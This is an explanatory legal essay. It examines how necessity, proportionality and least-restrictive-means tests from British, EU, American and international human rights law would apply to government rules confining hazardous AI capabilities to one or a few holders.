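# Necessity, Proportionality and Least Restrictive Means as Tests for Restricting AI Capabilities

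## What the tests ask and what is being restricted

Necessity, proportionality and least restrictive means are tests that courts and human rights bodies apply when a government limits a right or a freedom. Judges developed them in disputes over fairly ordinary regulation, such as rules on food, alcohol, professional licences and financial sanctions. The wording differs between legal systems, but judges ask broadly similar questions about what the government is trying to achieve, whether its measure helps, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

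Artificial intelligence is a new subject for these tests. Some AI models have become good enough at hacking that governments have begun to limit who may use them. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic, which forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described the outcome as "an emerging system of de facto licensing". The practical question is when a state may keep a dangerous AI capability from nearly everyone and leave it with one holder or a few.

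### The four questions

The version of the proportionality test that British courts use in human rights cases comes from a 2013 dispute between the Treasury and an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat. Lord Reed, a judge in the case, took its structure from a 1986 Canadian judgment, and the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) reproduces his list. A court asks whether the objective matters enough to justify limiting a protected right (legitimate aim), whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective (suitability), and whether a less intrusive measure could have been used "without unacceptably compromising" the objective (necessity). Finally, it weighs the severity of the measure's effects on people against its benefits (balance). In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court applied the same four questions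 to a challenge by a businessman whose assets ministers had frozen over Russia's war in Ukraine, although nobody alleged that he had committed a crime.

Robert Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014) describes a German case about Easter rabbits, which concerned a ban on puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. Protecting shoppers from that mistake was a legitimate aim, and the ban was suitable because taking the sweets off sale prevented the confusion. But the Federal Constitutional Court held that the ban was not necessary, because a duty to label the sweets would protect buyers just as effectively and intrude less. There was therefore no need to weigh the shoppers' confusion against the confectioners' losses.

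Measures fail the suitability test less often, because a measure passes if it advances its aim to some degree. Alexy's example of a failure is a law that made falconers pass a shooting examination to get a licence to hunt with birds. The court could not see how shooting skill helped anyone handle a falcon.

Balance is harder to pin down. Alexy's rule is that the more a measure damages one interest, the more important the competing interest must be, and he expresses this as a ratio:

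W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

Here I is how serious the harm to each interest is, scored 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. W₁ and W₂ are the importance of each interest in the abstract, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. A result above 1 favours the interest in the numerator, and exactly 1 is a stalemate, in which case the authorities may choose. Alexy's example is a satirical magazine that a court had ordered to pay damages to a disabled army officer. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the damages as a serious interference with free expression. One of the magazine's jokes had done the officer moderate harm at most, so with the other factors equal the ratio is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the award for that joke could not stand. A humiliating word for his disability had done serious harm, so the ratio is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and that part of the award survived.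 Alexy concedes that the numbers only stand for claims that somebody still has to argue for. The reliability term matters a good deal for AI because the danger is usually a forecast.

American courts apply a similar test, strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. In international law, the Siracusa Principles of 1984 give guidance on when states may limit civil and political rights. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the European proportionality test to the EU rule that requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risk. The paper covers how much testing a regulator may demand. Who may use the model afterwards is a separate and more contentious question.

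### Hazardous capability and concentrated control

A hazardous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute substantially to mass harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack on its own or helping someone make a biological weapon. The term describes the capability rather than the model because the same model also does many harmless things, which would be lost if a rule withdrew the whole model.

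Companies and governments have drawn lines of this kind for some years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which defines capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Regulators have used computing power as a stand-in for capability. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. This measure is imperfect because some narrow models need little computing power and can still be dangerous, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out. *MAIAM* also notes that these thresholds settle what a developer must do as capability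 rises but very little about who else may obtain the capability.

One way to fill that gap is concentrated control, in which only one or a few holders may possess or run models with a hazardous capability. A holder could be a government agency, a licensed company or an international body.

### From disclosure to a single holder

Concentrated control sits at the far end of a ladder of measures, and the necessity question is largely a matter of comparing its rungs.

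Disclosure is the mildest restriction because it doesn't take away anyone's access to AI capabilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

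Other measures involve testing and audits. An Illinois law, also effective from the start of 2027, adds independent compliance audits. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for independent evaluation, security controls and rapid incident reports. However, the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has published no draft or thresholds.

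A state can go further and require safeguards on a public model, so that anyone may use it but it refuses dangerous requests. One underlying system can have both a public and a restricted version, as with Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Safeguards work best while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

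Under vetted access, only users whose identity and purpose have been checked can use the model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation commentary published on 26 June, reported that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

Under per-release licensing, a developer needs official permission for every release. The American position on such licensing is muddled. As Just Security points out, section 3(c) of the June 2026 executive order on AI disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", while critics say the practice amounts to licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted on 13 October that the administration had still not released its review framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. China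 is more explicit, though about exports rather than domestic release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October that would add 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the export-control catalogue, requiring licences to export 26 and banning the export of 14. Because a licence operates before publication, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) classes it as a prior restraint, which American courts distrust.

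The most restrictive option is to let only one holder have a capability. Sastry and colleagues discuss two related ideas, a joint AI "megaproject" and a system in which several parties must consent to a risky training run. They also list concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through computing power, and advise using preemptive controls only for dangers that justify them.

Excluding everyone else would require extensive controls. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime to prevent the training of dangerous models, in which large clusters of AI chips are gathered in monitored data centres, chip production is closely tracked and some research is restricted. If catastrophically dangerous models already existed, even small clusters able to run them would need monitoring. According to the paper, containment might then prove "prohibitively difficult", and never training such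 models would cost far less. This is a problem for an exclusive holder, who has to train or keep models that are so hard to contain.

The ranking of restrictions by burden is rough. A licence that officials grant to almost every applicant may burden people less than a vetting scheme that admits only ten firms.

### When a milder measure defeats a harsher one

Most disputes depend on the rule that a milder measure can defeat a restriction only if it achieves the same level of protection. The level of protection is the amount of remaining risk that the state has decided to accept.

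The fullest British account of the rule is in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Lumsdon and others) v Legal Services Board* (2015), where barristers challenged a scheme under which judges would assess the competence of criminal advocates. Summarising EU law, the court explained that a state may choose its own level of protection for interests such as public health, so a more relaxed rule in a neighbouring country is little evidence against a stricter one. But the state's measure fails if less restrictive ones could clearly achieve its chosen level equally well. Spain lost when it required prior authorisation for large exports of cash, because a duty to declare the money beforehand would have let officials supervise it effectively. Germany lost because it inspected milk powder systematically when random checks would have sufficed.

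In *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017), the UK Supreme Court upheld the Scottish Parliament's plan to set a minimum price for alcohol, proposed at 50 pence per unit. The drinks industry argued that a higher tax would disturb trade less. The judges accepted this, but a tax would not have achieved the same thing. The policy was aimed at harmful drinking of cheap alcohol in deprived communities, whereas a tax would fall on drinkers across the board, and retailers could absorb it by selling below cost.

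To see how the rule affects AI restrictions, suppose a state is considering three measures against a model with a hazardous capability, and everyone agrees on how much risk would remain under each.

| Measure (invented figures) | Yearly risk of catastrophe that remains | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a public model | 1% | Light |
| Vetted access | 0.3% | Moderate |
| One exclusive holder | 0.2% | Heavy |

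If the state will accept a risk of 1%, safeguards are enough, and both vetted access and an exclusive holder go further than necessary. If it will accept no more than 0.5%, safeguards are no longer enough and vetted access becomes the least restrictive means. At 0.2%, only an exclusive holder meets the limit. The three cases differ only in the state's tolerance for risk, so a government that wanted an exclusive holder from the start could satisfy the necessity test by announcing a low enough tolerance.

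Moving from vetted access to an exclusive holder removes 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk, or one catastrophe in a thousand years on average. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that saves an expected thousand lives a year. The balance question is whether this benefit outweighs the losses to everyone whom vetted access would have admitted, including people who would use the model for defence or medicine, and the power that the sole holder acquires. Moving from safeguards to vetted access removes 0.7 points, seven times as much, for what may be a smaller extra burden. The comparison between vetted access and an exclusive holder is fair only if the latter's 0.2% includes catastrophes that the holder causes or lets happen through theft. If the real estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, nobody could be confident that 0.3% and 0.2% differ.

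Courts would not all decide this example the same way. Under the "equally well" standard of EU law, vetted access at 0.3% does not match a target of 0.2%, so it fails as an alternative. Lord Reed's wording is looser, and a judge applying it could find that the extra 0.1 percentage points does not "unacceptably" compromise the aim, and strike down the exclusive-holder rule at the necessity stage. EU courts also often do not consider balance as a separate question. In the alcohol case, Lord Mance observed for the UK Supreme Court that suitability and necessity do not address whether an aim is worth the burden of achieving it, and the court was unwilling to second-guess the value a legislature puts on health. If judges reason that way, the state's choice of 0.2% nearly decides the case.

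### Who has to prove it, and who is bound

The state bears the burden of proof. In European law it must support its restriction with evidence or analysis, though it need not prove that no other conceivable measure would work. According to the UK Supreme Court in the barristers' case, a state may take precautions against a serious risk before its full extent is clear, provided that the assessment rests on the best available science and is not purely hypothetical. A promise to revisit the measure also helps the state's case. For example, the Scottish law would lapse after six years unless renewed with parliament's approval, which counted in its favour.

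Requiring permission in advance must also be justified by showing that a later check would come too late to be effective. This condition distinguishes between AI models more sharply than capability thresholds do. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The case for a check before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models.

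These tests bind governments. In British human rights law, the judgment in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* frames proportionality as a question about the act of a public authority. A company that decides on its own to withhold a model does not have to prove necessity under these tests, though it may have other obligations. Cases that fall between the two are harder. If OpenAI did restrict GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, a court would have to decide whether the restriction was the government's act or the company's before it could ask any of the four questions.

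## Strict scrutiny and prior restraint in United States law

American judges ask much the same questions as European ones, but they first choose a level of review, which largely determines how much the government must prove.

| Level of review | What usually triggers it | What it takes for a law to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary economic and safety regulation | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim; the challenger must show that there is none |
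| Intermediate scrutiny | Limits on speech that do not depend on its content; many rules on commercial speech | An important aim, pursued without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Limits on speech because of its content; racial classifications; limits on some fundamental rights | A compelling aim, pursued by the least restrictive means that would work |

A legislature can also write a strict test into a statute, as Montana did in 2025 for government limits on private computing.

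The level of review doesn't track how heavy the restriction is. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, which is a very mild requirement. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the case in which Elon Musk's company xAI challenged this law as compelled speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but he applied the intermediate test for commercial speech rather than the lenient test that courts often apply to "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures, and he warned that xAI might still win. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had gone further with a different disclosure law. It applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that social media companies report on how they moderate subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, and it blocked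 the requirement.

A rule that reserves an AI capability for one holder could face any of the three levels of scrutiny. Lawyers dispute whether model weights (the trained parameters) are speech at all. If they are, the level would depend on how a court reads the rule. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that judges might see a safety test for dangerous behaviour as content-neutral, which would mean intermediate scrutiny. A rule against producing instructions for biological weapons looks more like a restriction on content, which would mean strict scrutiny.

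### The parts of strict scrutiny

The government must first show a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths is compelling in the abstract, but judges also want evidence that the danger exists. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court said that a state must identify an "actual problem" and that restricting speech must be "actually necessary to the solution".

The law must also be narrowly tailored. An overinclusive law restricts people or speech that have little to do with the problem. An underinclusive law leaves much of the problem unaddressed, which makes judges suspect that the government has some other motive. The fit need not be perfect, as the Supreme Court said in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), which Mark and Scher cite.

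The least restrictive means requirement is the American version of the necessity question. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a search for "the least restrictive means among available, effective alternatives". A milder measure defeats the law only if it would be at least as effective, which is close to the "equally well" standard of EU law. The two systems differ when it is uncertain whether the milder measure would work as well. In an American speech case, the challenger only has to propose a plausible alternative, and the government must then prove that it would be less effective. A European state has more room to take precautions while the science is unsettled.

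Strict scrutiny has no separate balancing stage. In *Brown* the Court repeated that a legislature may not create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the speech's value against its social costs. Congress therefore could not remove AI output from First Amendment protection just by finding that it does more harm than good.

### Untried alternatives

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000, reproduced by FindLaw) concerned adult cable channels. Cable companies scrambled these channels for households that had not paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes came through. Congress required operators to scramble the channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most operators chose the night hours, so for two-thirds of the day nobody in their areas could watch the channels, even in homes without children.

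A less restrictive rule already required operators to block a channel free of charge for any subscriber who asked. The government argued that this rule was ineffective because fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked during the 14 months when it was the only federal blocking rule in force. The Court accepted the figure but said it could also mean that subscribers had never heard of the rule or were not much bothered by leaking pictures. The evidence did not show which explanation was right, and Justice Kennedy wrote that in such a case "the tie goes to free expression".

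The law failed because of a better-advertised version of the blocking rule that the trial court had imagined. When the government objected that this version was hypothetical, Kennedy answered that the government had to prove it would be ineffective. By the same reasoning, a government could not justify limiting an AI capability to an exclusive holder just by showing that developers currently vet their users badly. It would also have to show that competent vetting would fail.

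The government had also failed to measure the problem. Its expert estimated that 39 million homes, with 29.5 million children, could receive the leaked signals, but nobody had surveyed how many did. An estimate of how many people could download a dangerous model has the same weakness, because it leaves out how many would want to misuse it and could succeed.

In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the internet. Under the Child Online Protection Act, operators of commercial websites that posted material harmful to minors risked a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. They could defend themselves by showing that they checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card. The challengers proposed filtering software on home computers instead. Filters blocked some harmless pages and missed some harmful ones, but the government's task was "not merely to show that a proposed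 less restrictive alternative has some flaws". The government had to show that filters were less effective than the Act. It had no figures on how often they failed, and a commission set up by Congress had rated filters between 6.5 and 7.4 for effectiveness and credit card checks 5.5. By five votes to four, the justices kept the law on hold until a full trial.

The Court had two further reasons that matter for AI. First, one witness had estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, where the Act had no effect but a filter would still work. An American rule that confines a capability to one holder has a similar gap if foreign developers publish comparable open-weight models. Second, the Court wanted an updated record because the trial court's findings were five years old and the number of internet hosts had since grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million. AI capabilities change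 much faster than that, so a government that proved its case with last year's tests of safeguards might have to prove it again.

### Proof of harm, and proof of effort

*Brown* struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that its legislature could predict such a link from competing psychological studies. Justice Scalia rejected this argument, writing that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bears the risk of uncertainty. Nearly all the research showed only correlations, and the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The psychologist on whom California mainly relied had conceded that television violence had effects of about the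 same size, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced them as well.

AI researchers make a comparison like the one with cartoons when they measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with other means already available. A government that shows only that a model can explain a dangerous technique has done little to justify restricting the model if a textbook explains the technique just as well.

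California had also left other media unrestricted, and the Court thought this alone was enough to defeat the ban. A rule that confines one developer's model to an exclusive holder while an equally capable rival stays on public sale would have the same defect.

A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion is relevant to the last step, from vetted access to a single holder. Despite the games industry's voluntary rating system, about 20% of under-17s could buy games rated for older players. Scalia wrote that the government "does not have a compelling interest in each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goals. A challenger would make the same argument about the tenth of a percentage point of catastrophe risk that separated vetted access from an exclusive holder in the invented example above. The government would argue that this risk is hardly comparable to a percentage point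 of compliance by game shops. That seems right, if the government can show that the tenth of a point is real.

Justice Alito agreed that the California law had to fall because it was too vague, but he thought the majority was too confident. In his view, judges should be cautious with new technology and slow to dismiss the judgment of legislators, who may understand its implications better. Scalia answered that the studies had examined the new technology and still did not prove the harm. Only Chief Justice Roberts joined Alito's opinion, so a government defending an AI restriction could usefully draw on its argument, but the opinion is not binding law.

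Governments can lose even under intermediate scrutiny, as Massachusetts did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). The state had made it a crime, with a few exceptions, to stand within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic. Because the rule depended on where people stood, not what they said, the Court did not apply strict scrutiny. Massachusetts argued that it had already tried milder approaches, but it could not identify a single prosecution under its existing laws in at least 17 years, and the last injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the state had not shown it "seriously undertook to address the problem" with the milder measures it already had.

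He also faulted the state for not considering methods that had worked elsewhere, and noted that no other state had such a law. That comparison helped the challengers, although in EU law a neighbour's more relaxed rule is only weak evidence against a stricter one. The state's case was also weaker because its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, while the rule covered every clinic in Massachusetts.

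Requiring a government to show that less restrictive measures have failed is awkward when a single failure could be catastrophic. Massachusetts could have spent a few years prosecuting people who blocked clinic doors and seen whether that worked. A government cannot run the same experiment with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. It has much less excuse for skipping the experiment when a model runs on its developer's servers, where it could gather evidence about vetted access before giving up on it.

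### Security cases in which judges accepted predictions

Courts have required less of the government when it restricts speech for national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American organisation wanted to teach law and peaceful conflict resolution to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, both of which the United States listed as terrorist groups. Federal law forbids giving such groups material support, including training. The Supreme Court applied a standard stricter than intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on this training.

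The government relied on findings by Congress and an affidavit from the State Department. It argued that support is fungible, since help with a group's peaceful activities frees resources for its violent ones. A group might also use negotiations to buy time. Mark and Scher emphasise that the Court did not require proof that either group was planning an imminent attack. The Court called the fight against terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order", and Roberts wrote that the government need not connect every piece of the puzzle before judges give weight to its conclusions.

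Mark and Scher argue that releasing a dangerous open-weight model raises the same concern, because it gives violent people resources they would otherwise lack. The comparison of harms is fair, but the restrictions differ considerably. The ban in *Holder* covered help given to particular groups or coordinated with them, and left Americans free to speak independently in their favour. An exclusive-holder rule shuts out hospitals, security firms and universities that have no connection with terrorism. *Holder* better supports a rule that denies access to listed people and organisations.

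The TikTok litigation is a closer analogy for AI restrictions, since it concerned a widely used technology and the challengers proposed several alternatives. A 2024 statute required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose the American app stores and hosting services it depended on. In December 2024 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit assumed without deciding that strict scrutiny applied, and still upheld the law.

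TikTok's main alternative was a draft security agreement that would have kept American users' data separate and let outsiders inspect its software. After long negotiations over the draft, officials concluded that they could not reliably check compliance and did not trust ByteDance to comply, and the judges deferred to that conclusion. The judges also found that milder proposals, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data collection, would be less effective than a sale.

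The TikTok case looks very different from *Playboy*, where the government lost to an alternative that existed only on paper. National security explains part of the difference, and the record explains part too. The government had hardly examined the alternative in *Playboy*, but officials in the TikTok case had studied theirs in detail and could explain why they rejected it.

The Supreme Court affirmed the result in January 2025 but applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and treated the worry about China collecting Americans' data as unrelated to the content of speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government did not have to choose the least restrictive means. The justices gave weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do and relied on the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed. They did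 not decide whether the law would have survived strict scrutiny.

In *Brown*, California relied on an earlier cable television case in which the Court had deferred to a legislature's predictions. Scalia replied that the earlier case involved a content-neutral rule and intermediate scrutiny. *Holder* is the main authority for deferring to predictions under a more demanding standard, and it concerned foreign terrorist groups. A government that wants the same deference for a rule excluding American companies and researchers would have to explain why the foreign threat requires excluding them.

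### Prior restraint

A prior restraint forbids speech before publication, and American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court has presumed such restraints unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, in which the government prohibits a publication outright, from administrative ones, in which a speaker needs a licence. They expect that classifying AI research would lead to classic restraints, while a licensing system for model releases would be an administrative one.

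The leading case is from 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The Supreme Court held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Mark and Scher quote the standard that lawyers usually take from the case, that disclosure must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". This phrase comes from Justice Stewart's concurrence, not the Court's short unsigned opinion. The documents' classification did not stop the newspapers or persuade the justices. The government would likewise need a court's support to stop a publisher who had obtained classified AI research.

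The government had more success in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that the information was destructive enough to "nullify the right to free speech" along with the right to life. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone produces it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing similar information. No higher court reviewed the order, so it is not binding precedent.

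*Progressive* is the best precedent for suppressing dangerous technical knowledge, but the injunction held for only about six months. An order against an open-weight release would become useless just as quickly if someone leaked a copy or another developer published an equivalent.

Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. They contrasted AI with the hydrogen bomb, whose destructive power the government could prove, and said that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. They wrote in September 2025, before the models that led to the June 2026 order, so the government could now offer better evidence of what AI can do. It would still have to connect that evidence to immediate damage from the particular release.

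Licensing is easier to defend. The Supreme Court set out the basic safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), after a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to state censors. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before a judge rules must be brief, and the judge must decide promptly. Mark and Scher draw on these safeguards and later licensing cases to set out four requirements for AI: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The Court does not require the *Freedman* safeguards for content-neutral rules on the time, place or manner of speech.

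A licensing agency could meet these requirements with published capability tests, a fixed deadline and a fast appeal, and Mark and Scher think such a system would probably survive. An exclusive-holder rule would have more trouble meeting them, because it refuses everyone but the holder in advance and leaves no applications to decide by a deadline. Mark and Scher warn that outright prohibitions could count as classic prior restraints. The government could let outsiders apply for access and give reasons when it refuses them, but the rule would then be close to vetted access.

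### What a government would have to file

If Congress confined all models with a certain cyberattack capability to one federal laboratory and the excluded developers sued, the government would need sworn evidence that the capability makes attacks substantially easier. The most useful evidence would be trials that compare attackers who have the model with attackers who have only public tools. Scores on written tests would be weaker evidence, because they do not show that anyone can carry out an attack. Records of real incidents would help establish an actual problem, as long as the government could show how much the model contributed.

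The government would then have to compare the laboratory with every plausible alternative that the developers propose, including improved versions that nobody has built. For safeguards, it could report how often skilled testers got past them and how much effort that took. For vetted access, it could report how many approved users misused the model or lost control of their accounts. It would need equivalent estimates for the laboratory, including theft by foreign intelligence services and misuse by its own staff. Suppose the estimates for vetted access run from 0.15% to 0.6% a year and those for the laboratory from 0.1% to 0.4%. Because the ranges overlap, the court could not tell from this evidence alone which measure is safer, and under *Playboy* the government would lose.

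After *McCullen*, the filing should also show that officials tried less restrictive tools or had a good reason not to. The TikTok case suggests that a persuasive account would consist of declarations by the officials who examined a specific proposal, explaining which parts they could not verify and why. A general statement that national security requires a single holder would be much weaker, and weaker still if officials wrote it after the lawsuit began.

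The government would also have to justify the rule's boundaries by explaining why the laboratory is safer than a company with similar security, what happens when a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, and why defenders of hospitals or power grids cannot have limited access. If the rule also stops people from publishing weights or research they already hold, a court would probably ask for proof of the direct and immediate damage that Stewart described. All of this evidence would have to be recent, and a commitment to repeat the tests would make the rule easier to defend as the models change.

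The excluded developers would probably focus on vetted access, because it is the alternative closest in effect to keeping the model in the laboratory and the government must prove that it would not work. Evidence that open-weight release is too dangerous would not help the government, since vetted access does not involve releasing the weights. The government would need data on how vetted users behave, which it could hardly collect without first allowing some vetted access.

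## The Siracusa Principles, European proportionality and state monopolies

Most of the American cases concern speech that a government wanted to keep from everyone, or from children. European judges have ruled on laws that gave one operator the sole right to broadcast, sell alcohol or run gambling, which is closer to concentrated control. Those rulings rest on general rules about when a state may limit rights, and international human rights law has its own version of these rules.

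### The Covenant and the Siracusa Principles

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a 1966 UN treaty that binds more than 170 states. It allows them to limit several rights when "necessary" for purposes such as national security, but it does not define the word. The usual guide to its meaning is the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which the United Nations circulated but did not write.

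Thirty-one experts from 18 countries, nearly all lawyers, drafted the *Siracusa Principles* at a conference in Sicily in spring 1984. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists, which organised the meeting, explained in its introduction to the published text (1985) that governments often used a supposed emergency or threat to national security as a pretext for repression. The drafters were therefore mainly worried about governments that exaggerate dangers. They gave less thought to governments that respond too slowly to real ones, which is the more common worry about AI.

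The Principles are not binding, because the experts who wrote them had no mandate from any government. Gostin helped draft the text, and he and Friedman write in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies* that the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted it in 1984. However, the UN's catalogue lists it as an attachment to a *Note verbale* (1984), a diplomatic note from the Dutch representative in Geneva. Habibi (2025), in *Informal Consensus-Building as an Emerging Praxis in International Human Rights Law*, traces the Dutch submission to a participant who worked at the Dutch foreign ministry and persuaded his government to sponsor the document.

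The text became influential anyway. According to Habibi, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, referred to it in its 2001 guidance on emergencies. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) used it to interpret the ban on "arbitrary" interference with privacy. This was slightly odd, since Habibi found that the drafters ran out of time to work out what "arbitrary" meant.

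An AI restriction could affect several Covenant rights. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any medium, so it covers people who want to publish research on a dangerous model and probably people who want to query one. Article 17 protects privacy, which matters for vetted access because someone has to check who the users are and may read what they type. Articles 2 and 26 forbid discrimination, so a rule that admits users by nationality would need a good reason.

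The right to life in Article 6, by contrast, favours regulation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though the likelihood is unknown. If they are right, a state must regulate, but it could do so through audits, vetted access or restriction to a single holder, and the duty alone doesn't determine which.

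The Covenant contains no right to property or to run a business, and only individuals can bring complaints under it. An AI company that lost its market to an exclusive holder would therefore get little help from it. The company's researchers and users would have a better claim, but they would struggle to use the Covenant in American courts because the United States ratified it with a declaration that its main articles are not self-executing.

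### What "necessary" requires

The Siracusa Principles use "necessary" more broadly than most courts do, to include the questions of legitimate aim and balance. Under Principle 10, a limitation is necessary if it rests on a ground that the relevant article recognises, responds to a pressing public or social need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. Principle 11 separately forbids a state to use more restrictive means than its purpose requires.

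The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27*, on freedom of movement, similarly requires a restriction to be the least intrusive measure that might achieve the desired result. Neither text covers a milder measure that would achieve nearly all of the purpose, which is the difficulty with vetted access.

Principle 12 places the burden of justifying a restriction on the state, which must rely on objective considerations. The Principles also require the restriction to be based on a law of general application that is already in force, clear, accessible to everyone and open to challenge. If officials privately ask a developer to limit a model to certain customers, as they reportedly did with GPT-5.6, there may be no such law, and excluded customers have no official decision to challenge. A licensing statute with published criteria would avoid this problem.

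The Principles also define the grounds a state may rely on, and each of the four most relevant to AI fits a different kind of danger.

| Ground | What the Siracusa Principles require | An AI danger that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Force, or a threat of force, against the nation's existence, territory or political independence | A hostile state uses a model to disable power and military networks |
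| Public health | A serious threat to health, and a measure aimed specifically at preventing disease or injury | A model helps someone make a pandemic pathogen |
| Public safety | Danger to people's lives or bodies, or serious damage to property | Automated attacks on hospitals or chemical plants |
| Rights of others | A conflict with other people's rights, with special weight for rights that the Covenant does not let states limit | Any danger to many lives |

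National security is a narrower ground for restrictions than governments tend to assume. Under Principle 30, it does not cover local or relatively isolated threats to law and order, so a wave of AI-assisted bank fraud would not qualify, even if the losses were large. Principle 31 rules out vague or arbitrary restrictions and requires safeguards against abuse.

Public safety fits most AI dangers better, but Article 19 does not list it among the reasons for limiting expression. A government that wanted to stop the publication of model weights or research would have to rely on national security, public order, public health or the rights of others. For biological weapons, public health looks like the natural choice, but the measure must then aim specifically at preventing disease or injury. A rule that restricted only a model's virology capability would therefore be easier to defend than one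 that restricted the whole model.

### Emergencies

Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state suspend, or "derogate from", some rights during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The Siracusa Principles interpret it strictly, requiring an exceptional danger that is actual or imminent and affects the whole population. The state must proclaim the emergency, notify the other parties to the Covenant immediately, and end the measures as soon as it can. The legislature must review the measures periodically, and the government's own judgment that they are necessary is not conclusive.

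Principle 54 creates the most difficulty for AI policy because it bars emergency measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". A government could claim an emergency if someone were using a stolen model to attack the country's power grid, but not on the basis of a forecast that next year's models will make such attacks possible. Emergency measures must also end, so they are a poor basis for giving one holder exclusive control of a capability, which would need to last as long as the capability remained dangerous.

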